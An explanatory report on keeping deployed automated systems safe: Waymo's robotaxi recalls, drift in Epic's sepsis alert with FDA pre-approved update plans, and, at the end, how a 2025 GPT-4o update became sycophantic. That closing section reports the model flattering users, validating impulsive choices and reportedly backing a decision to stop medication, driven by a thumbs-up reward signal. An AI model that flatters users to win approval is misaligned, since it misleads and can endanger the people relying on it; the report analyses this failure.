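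Waymo's engineers found the cause that month while investigating why the cars were passing school buses more often. The Field Safety Committee approved a hotfix on 30 October, and Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known incident. With the hotfix, the software no longer prioritized clearing the way for other vehicles over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo could in principle have rolled the cars back to the software they ran before August, but that would also have removed every other change in the release.

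The Safety Board decided on 2 December to issue a recall, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo's report, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles. The company knew of 12 related citations, issued between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reported that the Austin school district had told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district wanted Waymo to stop operating around schools when children were arriving and leaving. Waymo said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. According to the NTSB, its cars passed two more school buses in Austin in January 2026, one on the 12th, after a remote worker gave the car a wrong answer, and one on the 14th that was on a special-needs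 route.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

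### What the later incidents can prove

Most of the incidents came after the repair partly because that period was longer. Cars drove with the fault for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the update. Almost a year then passed before the query, including perhaps 36 weeks of school. If the repair had done nothing and the cars had met school buses equally often throughout, about 36 of every 45 incidents, or 80 percent, would have come afterwards. A larger fleet would push the share higher. The agency's word "majority" could mean 51 percent or 95 percent, and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's document, notes that the public cannot see the total either. The incidents could therefore have become much less frequent after the repair, even though most of them happened then.

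But the incidents had not stopped, possibly because the hotfix worked on the cause Waymo had found while other causes produced the same behaviour. The incident of 12 January fits this explanation, because changing how the software weighs blocking a bus against waiting for it would not correct a person who wrongly tells the car that there is no school bus with active signals. Chen reports that NHTSA wants to find out what caused the later incidents as well as whether the update worked, and it may well reach different answers to the two questions.

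Waymo's lack of citations since March is encouraging but weak evidence. The company receives a citation only if somebody sees an illegal pass and the police act on it. The first known incident did not lead to one. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

### Closed freeway lanes

In 2025 Waymo extended its freeway driving in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. The Field Safety Committee started meeting the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures.

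Those measures did not prevent the next group of incidents. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo limited freeway driving again the next day. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade described a ride home from San Mateo with his fiancée that month. He remembered thinking "We're going to die right here in the Waymo" as the car sped up among the construction signs with police chasing it.

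In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo gives two reasons for the fault. Sometimes the software did not recognise the construction zone. At other times it gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway, putting a sensible aim ahead of a more important one, as it had with the school buses.

The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better and give them more weight relative to other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Slowing down could help even when detection is uncertain, but doing so for every stray cone on a fast road would risk rear-end collisions. Waymo also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles in construction zones.

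Part of the remedy relied on people and information outside the car. Waymo changed its operations to better identify planned construction zones and keep cars out of them, and it gave remote workers more ability to help a car that had entered one. Advance information does little when police close a lane after a crash. Remote workers help only after the car has entered the zone, and this adds to their workload.

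Waymo began installing the update on 16 June, started returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and had updated all the affected vehicles by 29 June.

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo narrowed the cars' freeway operations on 6 November, but three more cars entered a construction zone marked with cones on 9 November, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a summary of the recall documents in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police running a rolling roadblock to slow the traffic behind them. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the officers blocked that too. Waymo added further restrictions on 10 and 11 November.

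On 11 November, without waiting for another fix, California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's driverless-car permit to bar its cars from freeways. The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A department spokesman told Rivers that workers and equipment had been present in the construction zones the cars entered. The order applied only in California, but by 17 November Waymo had stopped freeway driving everywhere. It had been offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

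On 19 November, Waymo filed recall 26E086, covering 4,488 vehicles. At the end of the month it was still developing the final remedy, and the cars were staying off freeways.

The June repair was incomplete, though it may have made such incidents less common. At least the three cars on 9 November drove into a marked construction zone, which the June remedy was meant to prevent. Other incidents may be different. Waymo attributes the new recall to "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep going, a description that also covers closures without construction. The new recall also includes cars with the sixth-generation driving system, while the June recall covered only the fifth. Some of the 11 incidents may therefore have had causes that the June software change did not address.

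### Keeping the cars away from the problem

Both freeway recalls began with a limit on the cars' operating domain. This is a good temporary repair because a car that never enters a freeway cannot drive into a closed freeway lane, even if nobody yet understands the software fault. Waymo can also impose the limit in a day, whereas the June software took about four weeks from the second group of incidents to the first installation.

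Waymo used the same approach for flooded roads. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company explains that on faster roads a car might slow for deep water without stopping. Floodwater had washed one of its cars off a road in San Antonio. By 20 April Waymo had updated its maps and restricted the weather in which it would operate. It filed the recall on 6 May without a final remedy, and NHTSA replied that the company must file an amended report describing the remedy. By October Waymo said it had fixed the fault, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

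A limit on where the cars can drive is less reliable when the area to avoid is hard to define. Freeways are easy to mark on a map, but freeway lanes that might be closed on a given night are not, which may be why more cars got through three days after the narrower restriction of 6 November. School buses pose a similar problem. The Austin district asked for a limit around schools, but buses stop along their whole routes, so a reliable limit would have to keep the cars off much of the city every school morning and afternoon.

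Keeping the cars off freeways also makes the permanent repair harder to test, because they collect no evidence of how the new software handles closures there. Waymo can use simulation, a test track or cars with a safety driver on board, but it has to lift the restriction to learn how the driverless fleet performs. In June it lifted the restriction before the last cars had the update, though it may have sent only updated cars back to the freeway.

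### An officer's signal

Waymo filed another recall, 26E087, on 19 November for a fault it had already repaired. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car approached an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled it to stop, and it stopped at the line. Passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. When the intersection looked clear, the car drove forward without a signal to go and collided with a vehicle that had been hidden.

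The software had recognised the signal but stopped acting on it once the officer was out of sight, according to Tiền Phong. Waymo identified no other collision with this cause. It began sending out an update in mid-September, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car website's account of the filing. It finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, and filed the recall 13 days later.

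| Recall | Fault | Limit on driving | Software update | Filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084 | Driving on past stopped school buses | None listed | 5–17 November 2025 | 10 December 2025 |
| 26E026 | Slowing but not stopping for flooded lanes | Weather limits and new maps by 20 April 2026 | Complete by October 2026, according to Waymo | 6 May 2026 |
| 26E035 | Entering freeway construction zones | Freeway limits in April and May 2026 | 16–29 June 2026 | June 2026 |
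| 26E086 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | Limits from 6 November 2026, then no freeways | Still in development at the end of November 2026 | 19 November 2026 |
| 26E087 | Driving on after losing sight of a traffic officer | None reported | Mid-September to 6 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 |

The officer's-signal recall may be the one fix among these that held, but a finished update means only that the software is in the cars. Waymo had also finished the school-bus update before filing, and NHTSA was questioning that repair a year later.

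The fault itself gives better grounds for optimism, because it is narrow and engineers can stage it on a test track. A person signals the car to stop, a lorry drives between them, and the engineers see whether the car still waits. They can repeat this with different vehicles, uniforms and lighting until they are fairly confident that it will. They would also have to check that the car doesn't remember the signal for too long and keep waiting after the person has left. Closed freeway lanes are much more varied, and a test track can reproduce only a few of the possible layouts.

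### How many clean miles a repair needs

Suppose a fault causes incidents at an average rate of *r* per mile, and that each incident is independent of the others. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is then

e^(−rn)

After *n* clean miles, the 95 percent upper bound on *r* is the rate that would give a clean run of that length a 5 percent chance. Any higher rate would make the run even less likely. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives *r* = −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*.

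Suppose Waymo sees a fault once in 2 million miles and installs a repair. If the true rate is one in 2 million and the repair does nothing, the next 2 million miles will still be free of the fault 37 percent of the time. After 6 million clean miles, the upper bound on the fault rate is 3 divided by 6 million, or one in 2 million, which is no lower than the old rate. Waymo would need 60 million clean miles to support a claim that the fault is now ten times rarer.

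At 2 million miles a week, the fleet would cover 6 million miles in three weeks and 60 million in thirty. If one more incident happened along the way, the fleet would need about 9.5 million miles instead of 6 million to bring the bound down to the old rate.

These assumed numbers are fairly close to the real ones. Waymo's 12 school-bus citations came within about seven weeks, which at 2 million miles a week is one for every 1.2 million miles. A fault this common produces enough incidents to estimate its rate. With only one incident, even the rate before the fix is very uncertain, because one incident in 2 million miles is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about one in 360,000 miles and one in 80 million.

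The calculation assumes that the cars meet the dangerous situation as often after the repair as before, that somebody notices every incident, and that the software stays the same. Waymo's August 2025 release broke the last assumption. The cars already had the feature that keeps them out of the way of buses, and had driven without showing the fault before then. Those miles were no evidence of how the feature would behave with the new predictions.

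Incidents at road closures are not independent of one another. The 13 incidents behind the June recall happened on only three dates: one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. One badly marked closure can mislead every Waymo car that reaches it that night, and a month without such a closure produces no incidents even if the software is poor.

If incidents come in groups, the simple formula can apply only to the number of groups, and the incident-free distance needed to show that a repair worked must be multiplied by the average group size. Thirteen incidents on three dates average 4.3 per date, so the 6 million miles in the example become about 26 million. The correction is rough because the five Phoenix cars may have met more than one closure, but the simple formula clearly makes a repair look proven too early.

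The freeway service may have gone through such a period without incidents. Waymo's cars returned to freeways from 25 June. The eight incidents in the November recall began 14 weeks later and occurred over about five weeks. If the recall documents cover every incident, an engineer checking the record in late September would have seen none in three months.

Counting encounters with closures is more informative than counting miles because it measures the risk at each closure. If Waymo's cars met 300 separate closures and entered none, the same formula would put the upper bound at 3/300, or 1 percent per closure. That would still be too high for a large fleet that meets closures every night. The closures would also have to be as varied as real ones, and a hundred cars passing the same cones would count as little more than one encounter.

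### Waymo's answer

Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* quotes a Waymo spokesperson calling the November recalls "standard steps" in testing and refining the technology as it expands to harder conditions. This defense has some merit. Carmakers also recall vehicles, and it is better for a company to find a fault through its own monitoring before the police do than to wait for complaints. Waymo can also correct its fleet within days, faster than anyone could correct a bad habit among a million human drivers.

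"Refining" describes the freeway service less convincingly, because Waymo restricted it in April, May and November for closely related faults. Each time Waymo returned cars to freeways, people working there bore much of the risk that the repair was incomplete.

The company also points to its crash record, saying in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Rivers repeats a more recent claim of 95 percent fewer serious crashes.

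If the comparison is sound, it shows whether Waymo's cars injure fewer people overall than human drivers do over the same distance. The faults do not undermine that result, because the cars had them during many of the miles compared, so any injuries the faults caused should already be in the totals. A city deciding whether to ban robotaxis from all its streets should give the result a lot of weight.

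In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo describes its published comparison as one for surface streets, which exclude freeways, so the comparison provides little evidence about freeway driving. Crashes at freeway speed are more violent, and the people in a construction zone are on foot.

An average over all driving can also hide poor performance in a rare situation. Robotaxis drive very few of their miles near stopped school buses, so they could handle those buses worse than human drivers do and still have far fewer injuries overall. Waymo's claim that its cars are better than human drivers around school buses would address this directly, but the company gave no figures to support it in the recall filing.

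The lack of collisions in the 11 closed-lane incidents is also little reassurance. Even if each incident had a 24 percent chance of a collision, 11 in a row without one would happen about 5 percent of the time.

Outsiders also cannot tell from the crash record whether a particular repair worked, because most of the crashes in it did not involve school buses or closed lanes. To judge a repair, they would need to know how many stopped school buses or closed lanes the cars encountered before and after the update, and how many they handled wrongly. In the school-bus and June freeway filings, Waymo reported incidents but not the number of encounters.

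## A hospital's sepsis alert and updates approved in advance

Hospitals keep a record of every patient, whether or not their software raised an alarm, so they can count the kind of encounters that Waymo's recall filings left out. Researchers have used such records to track one widely used sepsis alert through the COVID-19 pandemic and through the alert's later replacement.

The alert predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the organs start to fail. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites estimates that sepsis puts 1.7 million American adults in hospital each year, and that mortality rises by 4 percent for each hour treatment is delayed. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software to hospitals, released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the model uses a patient's record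 to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100. The University of Michigan's hospital set the alert to go off at a score of 6.

The alert only warns clinicians. It decides on its own when to do so, but it cannot order a test or give a drug. It is much less autonomous than a robotaxi, but it still needs upkeep. Epic is its developer and each hospital is an operator.

### Michigan switches off the alert

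In the spring of 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital reported that sepsis alerts had risen to a level that "felt untenable", according to the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. In April, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, the committee that oversees its clinical AI switched the alerts off. Karandeep Singh, a doctor and researcher at the university, headed the committee.

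Singh and his co-authors blamed drift, which they call dataset shift. Their letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), explains that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that once suggested a bacterial infection might now come from the coronavirus. Epic had fixed the model's weights before that virus appeared, so the model could not account for this.

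Alerts also rose outside Michigan. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. Patient numbers fell by 35 percent, from 10,159 to 6,634, while alerts rose by 43 percent, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 percent.

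Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so many of their healthier patients were gone, but this explains only part of the change. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, 953 alerts a day would come to 14 percent of the remaining patients, and the actual figure was 21 percent. The other 410 alerts a day must have another cause. The patients who filled the beds were sicker, and the model may also have become less accurate.

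Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so they could not separate real cases of sepsis from false alarms. The letter's claim that the alerts were spurious therefore rests on the judgement of people at the hospital. They may well have been right, but the committee had good reason to act even if they were wrong. Nurses can respond to only so many alerts. Hospitals had also designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections, so even a correct warning about a COVID-19 patient might have prompted the wrong response.

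The committee had few other options. It could not retrain Epic's model itself, and raising the threshold would have reduced the alerts but missed more cases of sepsis. According to the letter, the committee decommissioned the alert. But *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original version was triggering alerts at Michigan again before the hospital replaced it in November 2024.

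### How good the alert was before the pandemic

The alert had performed poorly even with ordinary patients. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, looked back at 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. They checked the model's scores against a definition of sepsis that combined federal surveillance criteria with diagnosis codes and physical signs. By that definition, 7 percent of the hospitalisations (2,552) involved sepsis.

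Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The model's AUC at Michigan was 0.63.

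With the threshold at 6, the alert went off in 6,971 hospitalisations, but only 843 of these involved sepsis. It missed another 1,709 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it caught, was 33 percent. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis for whom it did not go off, was 83 percent.

Many of the 843 patients were already getting treatment. *External Validation* found that the alert identified only 183 patients who had not received timely antibiotics. That is one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert, or about four a week. If the rate was similar in April 2020, the hospital lost few useful warnings by switching the alert off.

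In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh objected to Epic's definition of sepsis, not its calculations. He said the company had relied on billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical use. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. When researchers gave the model only data from before a patient's tests and treatment, it did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

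The model had these weaknesses before the patients changed. A hospital that watched only for a decline in performance could have found none and kept using the model.

### Three kinds of drift

Let *x* stand for everything the model receives about a patient, such as temperature and blood results, and let *y* stand for whether the patient has sepsis. Drift can then be a change in any of three probabilities:

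- P(x), the mix of inputs. A hospital may start to admit older patients, or its laboratory may measure blood differently.
- P(y), how common the outcome is. Sepsis may become rarer because the hospital gets better at preventing infections.
- P(y|x), the probability of the outcome for a given set of inputs. The same fever may indicate a lower risk of bacterial sepsis during a viral epidemic.

They often change together, since P(y) is the average of P(y|x) across all the patients. Even so, a change in P(y) alone can do a lot of damage to an alert. The share of alerts that are correct, called the positive predictive value, is:

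(sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

When prevalence, the share of patients with sepsis, falls, a smaller share of the alerts are correct, even if nobody changes the model. In a group of 1,000 patients where 7 percent have sepsis, the Michigan figures imply that the alert catches about 23 of the 70 cases and goes off falsely for 158 of the other 930 patients, so about 13 percent of its alerts are correct. If only 3.5 percent have sepsis, it catches 11 or 12 of the 35 cases and goes off falsely for 164 of the other 965 patients, so only about 7 percent of its alerts are correct.

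The nurses would have trouble noticing this from the number of alerts, which falls only from 181 to 176. They would do almost as much checking but find half as many patients with sepsis.

Strictly, P(y|x) has changed in this example too. If patients with sepsis look the same as before but there are fewer of them, any given set of readings now indicates a lower risk. Engineers can often correct this by recalibrating the model, which means rescaling its scores without changing how it ranks patients. During the pandemic, the model may have ranked patients in the wrong order, placing a feverish COVID-19 patient above one who had bacterial sepsis. Engineers would need to retrain the model to correct that order.

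Before a hospital knows which patients developed sepsis, it can directly observe only changes in P(x), by comparing this fortnight's patients with last year's. Changes in P(y) normally show up only after doctors have made their diagnoses. Statisticians can sometimes estimate P(y) from the alert rate if they assume that sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same, but five fewer alerts per 1,000 patients would be hard to tell from chance. Detecting a change in P(y|x) also requires outcomes, and P(x) may look normal throughout. A doctor may be the first to notice that the warnings no longer match what she sees at the bedside, so Finlayson and colleagues want hospitals to make it easy for clinicians to report problems and to tell them what happened to their reports.

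Some changes in the inputs matter more than others. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* tested a monitoring system that compared hospital data over a rolling 14-day window. The system detected shifts when doctors changed how often they ordered two blood tests, but not when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of a test for heart damage. The letter by Finlayson and colleagues gives the same switch as an example of a change that could mislead a model, because it alters how doctors should interpret the result. The switch may have been harmless at those two hospitals, but a system that watches only the inputs could also miss a change in what they mean.

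Drift can also be so slow that a ward might never notice it. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and gave seven more false alarms than it had in the earlier period.

### The revised model

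Epic released a second version in November 2022. It replaces the original's single weighted formula with a large set of decision trees, and each hospital can tune it using data from its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it in 227,091 hospital visits at Michigan and three other health systems, all of which had tuned it before use. The original version kept calculating scores without showing them to anyone, so the researchers could compare the two versions on the same patients.

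The revised model did better at every site. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When the researchers set both models to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of the revised model's alerts were correct, compared with 7 to 14 percent of the original's. The revised model still performed well when they counted only scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, which addresses much of the earlier criticism that the model relied on what doctors had already done.

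Michigan had the weakest results, with an AUC of 0.82 and 13 percent of alerts correct. The test also left out patients who developed sepsis within their first hour and before a blood count was available, because Epic says scores are unreliable at that stage. At Michigan, this exclusion removed 30 percent of sepsis cases. If the model catches 60 percent of the rest, it catches about 42 percent of all sepsis cases.

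The score needed to catch 60 percent of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A threshold copied from one hospital to another could therefore produce far too many alerts or far too few. Staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts, depending on the site, to find one patient who would develop sepsis within four hours. A hospital can silence repeated alerts for eight hours, which reduces their number but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

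The study did not examine whether patients were more likely to survive. It supports replacing the original version with the revised one, but is much weaker evidence that either version improves care.

### Updates that FDA reviews in advance

When a company changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, it must generally apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. This makes it difficult to update machine-learning models, which may need retraining many times. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews a set of future changes along with the device, and the company can then make those changes without a new application.

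FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists the planned changes and the performance they should achieve. The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, and includes pass marks set in advance. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and shows how the tests will control the risks.

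The August 2025 edition of FDA's guidance keeps these parts. A draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, IMDRF (2025), proposes the same structure for other countries. FDA's guidance is not binding, but a company that departs from a plan FDA has authorised risks legal action, including seizure of the device. Plans are available only for software that counts as a medical device under American law.

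### One retraining, step by step

In this invented example, FDA has authorised a company's sepsis alert with such a plan. The description of modifications allows the company to retrain the model on recent patients up to twice a year. The inputs must stay the same, and the alert must still be for adults in hospital.

Under the protocol, the company collects a year of records from five hospitals, sets aside a fifth of the patients for testing, and retrains the model on the rest. On the test patients, the new version must catch at least 60 percent of sepsis cases, and at least 20 percent of its alerts must be correct. If it passes, each hospital runs it for four weeks before showing its alerts to staff, and keeps the old version in case it has to switch back.

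The impact assessment lists fewer false alarms as an expected benefit. It also lists the risk that a model retrained during an epidemic will learn too much from patients with the epidemic disease and miss sepsis after surgery. The protocol therefore requires the model to catch at least 55 percent of sepsis cases among surgical patients in a separate test.

Now a new respiratory virus arrives and the number of alerts doubles. The company retrains the model. The new version catches 63 percent of cases overall and 58 percent among surgical patients, and 22 percent of its alerts are correct. It passes, and after the silent run the company installs it without needing to apply to FDA. The company also documents the change and updates the labelling so that hospitals know how the new version performs.

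If the new version had caught only 48 percent of cases among surgical patients, it would have failed, and installing it anyway would have violated the plan. The engineers might instead discover that the model works much better with a virus test result as an extra input. But the description did not include new inputs, so the company would probably have to submit a new application.

### Faster, but not immediate

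The case for these plans is that patients benefit from quicker repairs. FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a set of guiding principles, argues that they can help companies manage risks promptly through monitoring and maintenance. A lengthy review of an update may keep a drifted model in use, which can be dangerous too.

Retraining still takes time, because the company needs patients with known outcomes. To estimate a sensitivity of about 60 percent to within 5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, it needs roughly

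1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² ≈ 370

test patients with sepsis. Michigan had about eight cases a day in 2019, so one hospital of that size would need around 46 days to collect them, and more to collect separate patients for training. For a group that makes up a tenth of the cases, the test patients alone would take well over a year. Several hospitals could pool their data, but each might have drifted differently. Verifying a fix for a rare fault, such as Waymo's at closed freeway lanes, takes longer still.

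Michigan's committee switched off the sepsis alert within four weeks of the first COVID-19 case. Retraining the model that quickly would have been difficult, even if the FDA had approved the update in advance. A hospital therefore needs the power to switch off an alert as well as a plan for repairing it.

### Tests chosen before the problem

The main worry about a predetermined plan is that approval depends on tests the company designed before it knew what would go wrong. A company writing its protocol in 2019 would have had no reason to include a test on COVID-19 patients. By spring 2020, a retrained model could have passed its tests on a year of data from mostly ordinary patients while doing badly on the patients then in the wards.

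Whether a model passes can depend on how it is tested. If a plan had required an AUC of at least 0.75, Epic's original model would have passed with the company's figures and definition of sepsis, and failed with those of the Michigan researchers. A reviewer would therefore have to look closely at how the company defines a case. A model with a high AUC can also create a heavy workload. The revised model would pass at all four health systems, although at Michigan seven of every eight alerts were false.

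FDA can challenge a weak definition or pass mark when it reviews the plan, and it advises companies to consider patients of different ages, sexes, races and degrees of illness. These measures help prevent foreseeable mistakes but can do little about a new disease. A sensible plan could require the company to test each update on patients from the most recent month and postpone it if there were too few, though that would sacrifice some of the speed that makes these plans attractive.

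### Who monitors the model

The plan governs what a company does when it changes a model, but somebody still has to notice that the model needs changing. There is little sign that hospitals or companies do this consistently. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians published in 2026, states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated and that monitoring is rarely funded. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites research by Dolin and others in which only about 9 percent of the healthcare AI models approved by FDA had plans for surveillance after release, though some of the others may be monitored informally.

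The slow spread of Epic's revised model is more direct evidence. In August 2025, almost three years after its release, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, according to Epic's figures in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues. More than 100 organisations were still using the original. Some may have had good reasons to wait, since the new version needs tuning and local testing, but releasing a better model evidently does not get it into every hospital.

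A hospital also has to monitor changes to its other software. Finlayson and colleagues warn that a routine update to the electronic record can change the definition of a variable, so that the model receives a different quantity under the same name. They recommend that the IT department tell the AI committee about any change that affects a model's inputs, and that the committee then check the model's inputs and outputs closely. They also suggest running a model silently before using it with a new group of patients. This is a lot of work for a small hospital without its own data scientists, but European law will make some hospitals responsible for monitoring.

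Even a well-staffed hospital may struggle to measure whether a sepsis alert is still accurate, because clinicians who respond to the alert can prevent the outcome it predicted. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes this problem. Suppose an alert goes off for 100 patients, 20 of whom would develop sepsis without early antibiotics, and the antibiotics prevent it in 10 of them. The records will show 10 correct alerts instead of 20, so the alert will appear to have become half as accurate. A model retrained on those records may then classify similar patients as low-risk.

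Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In the 2026 test of Epic's model, a patient counted as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert could prompt a doctor to do both for a borderline patient, who would then count as having sepsis partly because of the alert. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis had not become more common after the new version arrived, which makes a large error of this kind less likely. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, so that neither could influence treatment, but the hospitals depended on the alerts and could not turn them off for a test.

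## Chat assistants made worse by their own maintenance: GPT-4o and Claude in 2025

Companies that make chat assistants seldom learn whether an answer was right or helped the user, whereas a hospital eventually learns which patients had sepsis, even if early treatment distorts the count. The companies judge an update by test questions, staff impressions and user reactions. In 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each released changes that made their assistants worse, and both times the automated tests did not detect the decline.

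### What the company can change

A chat assistant's answers depend on the model's weights, which engineers change by retraining, and on the company's system prompt, a set of standing instructions about things like tone and length, which staff can edit as text. They also depend on the serving software that runs the model, which sends each request to a suitable server and picks the words of the answer from the probabilities the model calculates. Products built on a model, such as Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code, add software that controls, for example, how much of the earlier conversation the model receives.

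The company can repair some of these parts faster than others. Staff can edit a system prompt in an evening. In April 2025, OpenAI took about a day to return all ChatGPT users to an earlier model. Training a corrected model takes much longer. A model's version name normally identifies only its weights, so users can get worse answers even when the name and weights have not changed.

### From a candidate to a release

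OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the model in ChatGPT. Engineers start with a model already trained on a large body of data and train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers often test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one candidate update.

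OpenAI then runs automated tests on the candidate in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Safety tests can block a release, but in April 2025 they dealt mainly with harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also talk to the candidate at length, which OpenAI informally calls a vibe check. If all this goes well, the company runs an A/B test, in which it gives the candidate to a small number of users and compares their ratings and habits with those of other users.

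A staged release follows, during which staff watch for problems and are ready to restore the previous version. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company handles changes to its serving software in much the same way, releasing them first to a small "canary" group.

### Why GPT-4o began to flatter people

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in April 2025, when OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly users. OpenAI updated the model that month with several changes, meant partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

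The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Another user wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

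OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. In an invented example, the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. Training uses a weighted average of the two. With 40 percent of the weight on thumbs, the honest answer scores higher, 0.68 to 0.66. With 50 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

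The tipping point is about 43 percent. If the thumbs signal began at 36 percent, two changes that each added 4 points would pass when tested alone but fail together. Waymo's school-bus fault arose from the same kind of interaction.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements to support it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the *New York Times*, gave much the same explanation, that the company had put too much weight on conversations that users liked.

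### The testers who objected

Users also liked the flattering answers in the A/B test. The test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which were much of the same evidence used in the new reward signal. It was therefore unlikely to show that pleasing users had become the problem.

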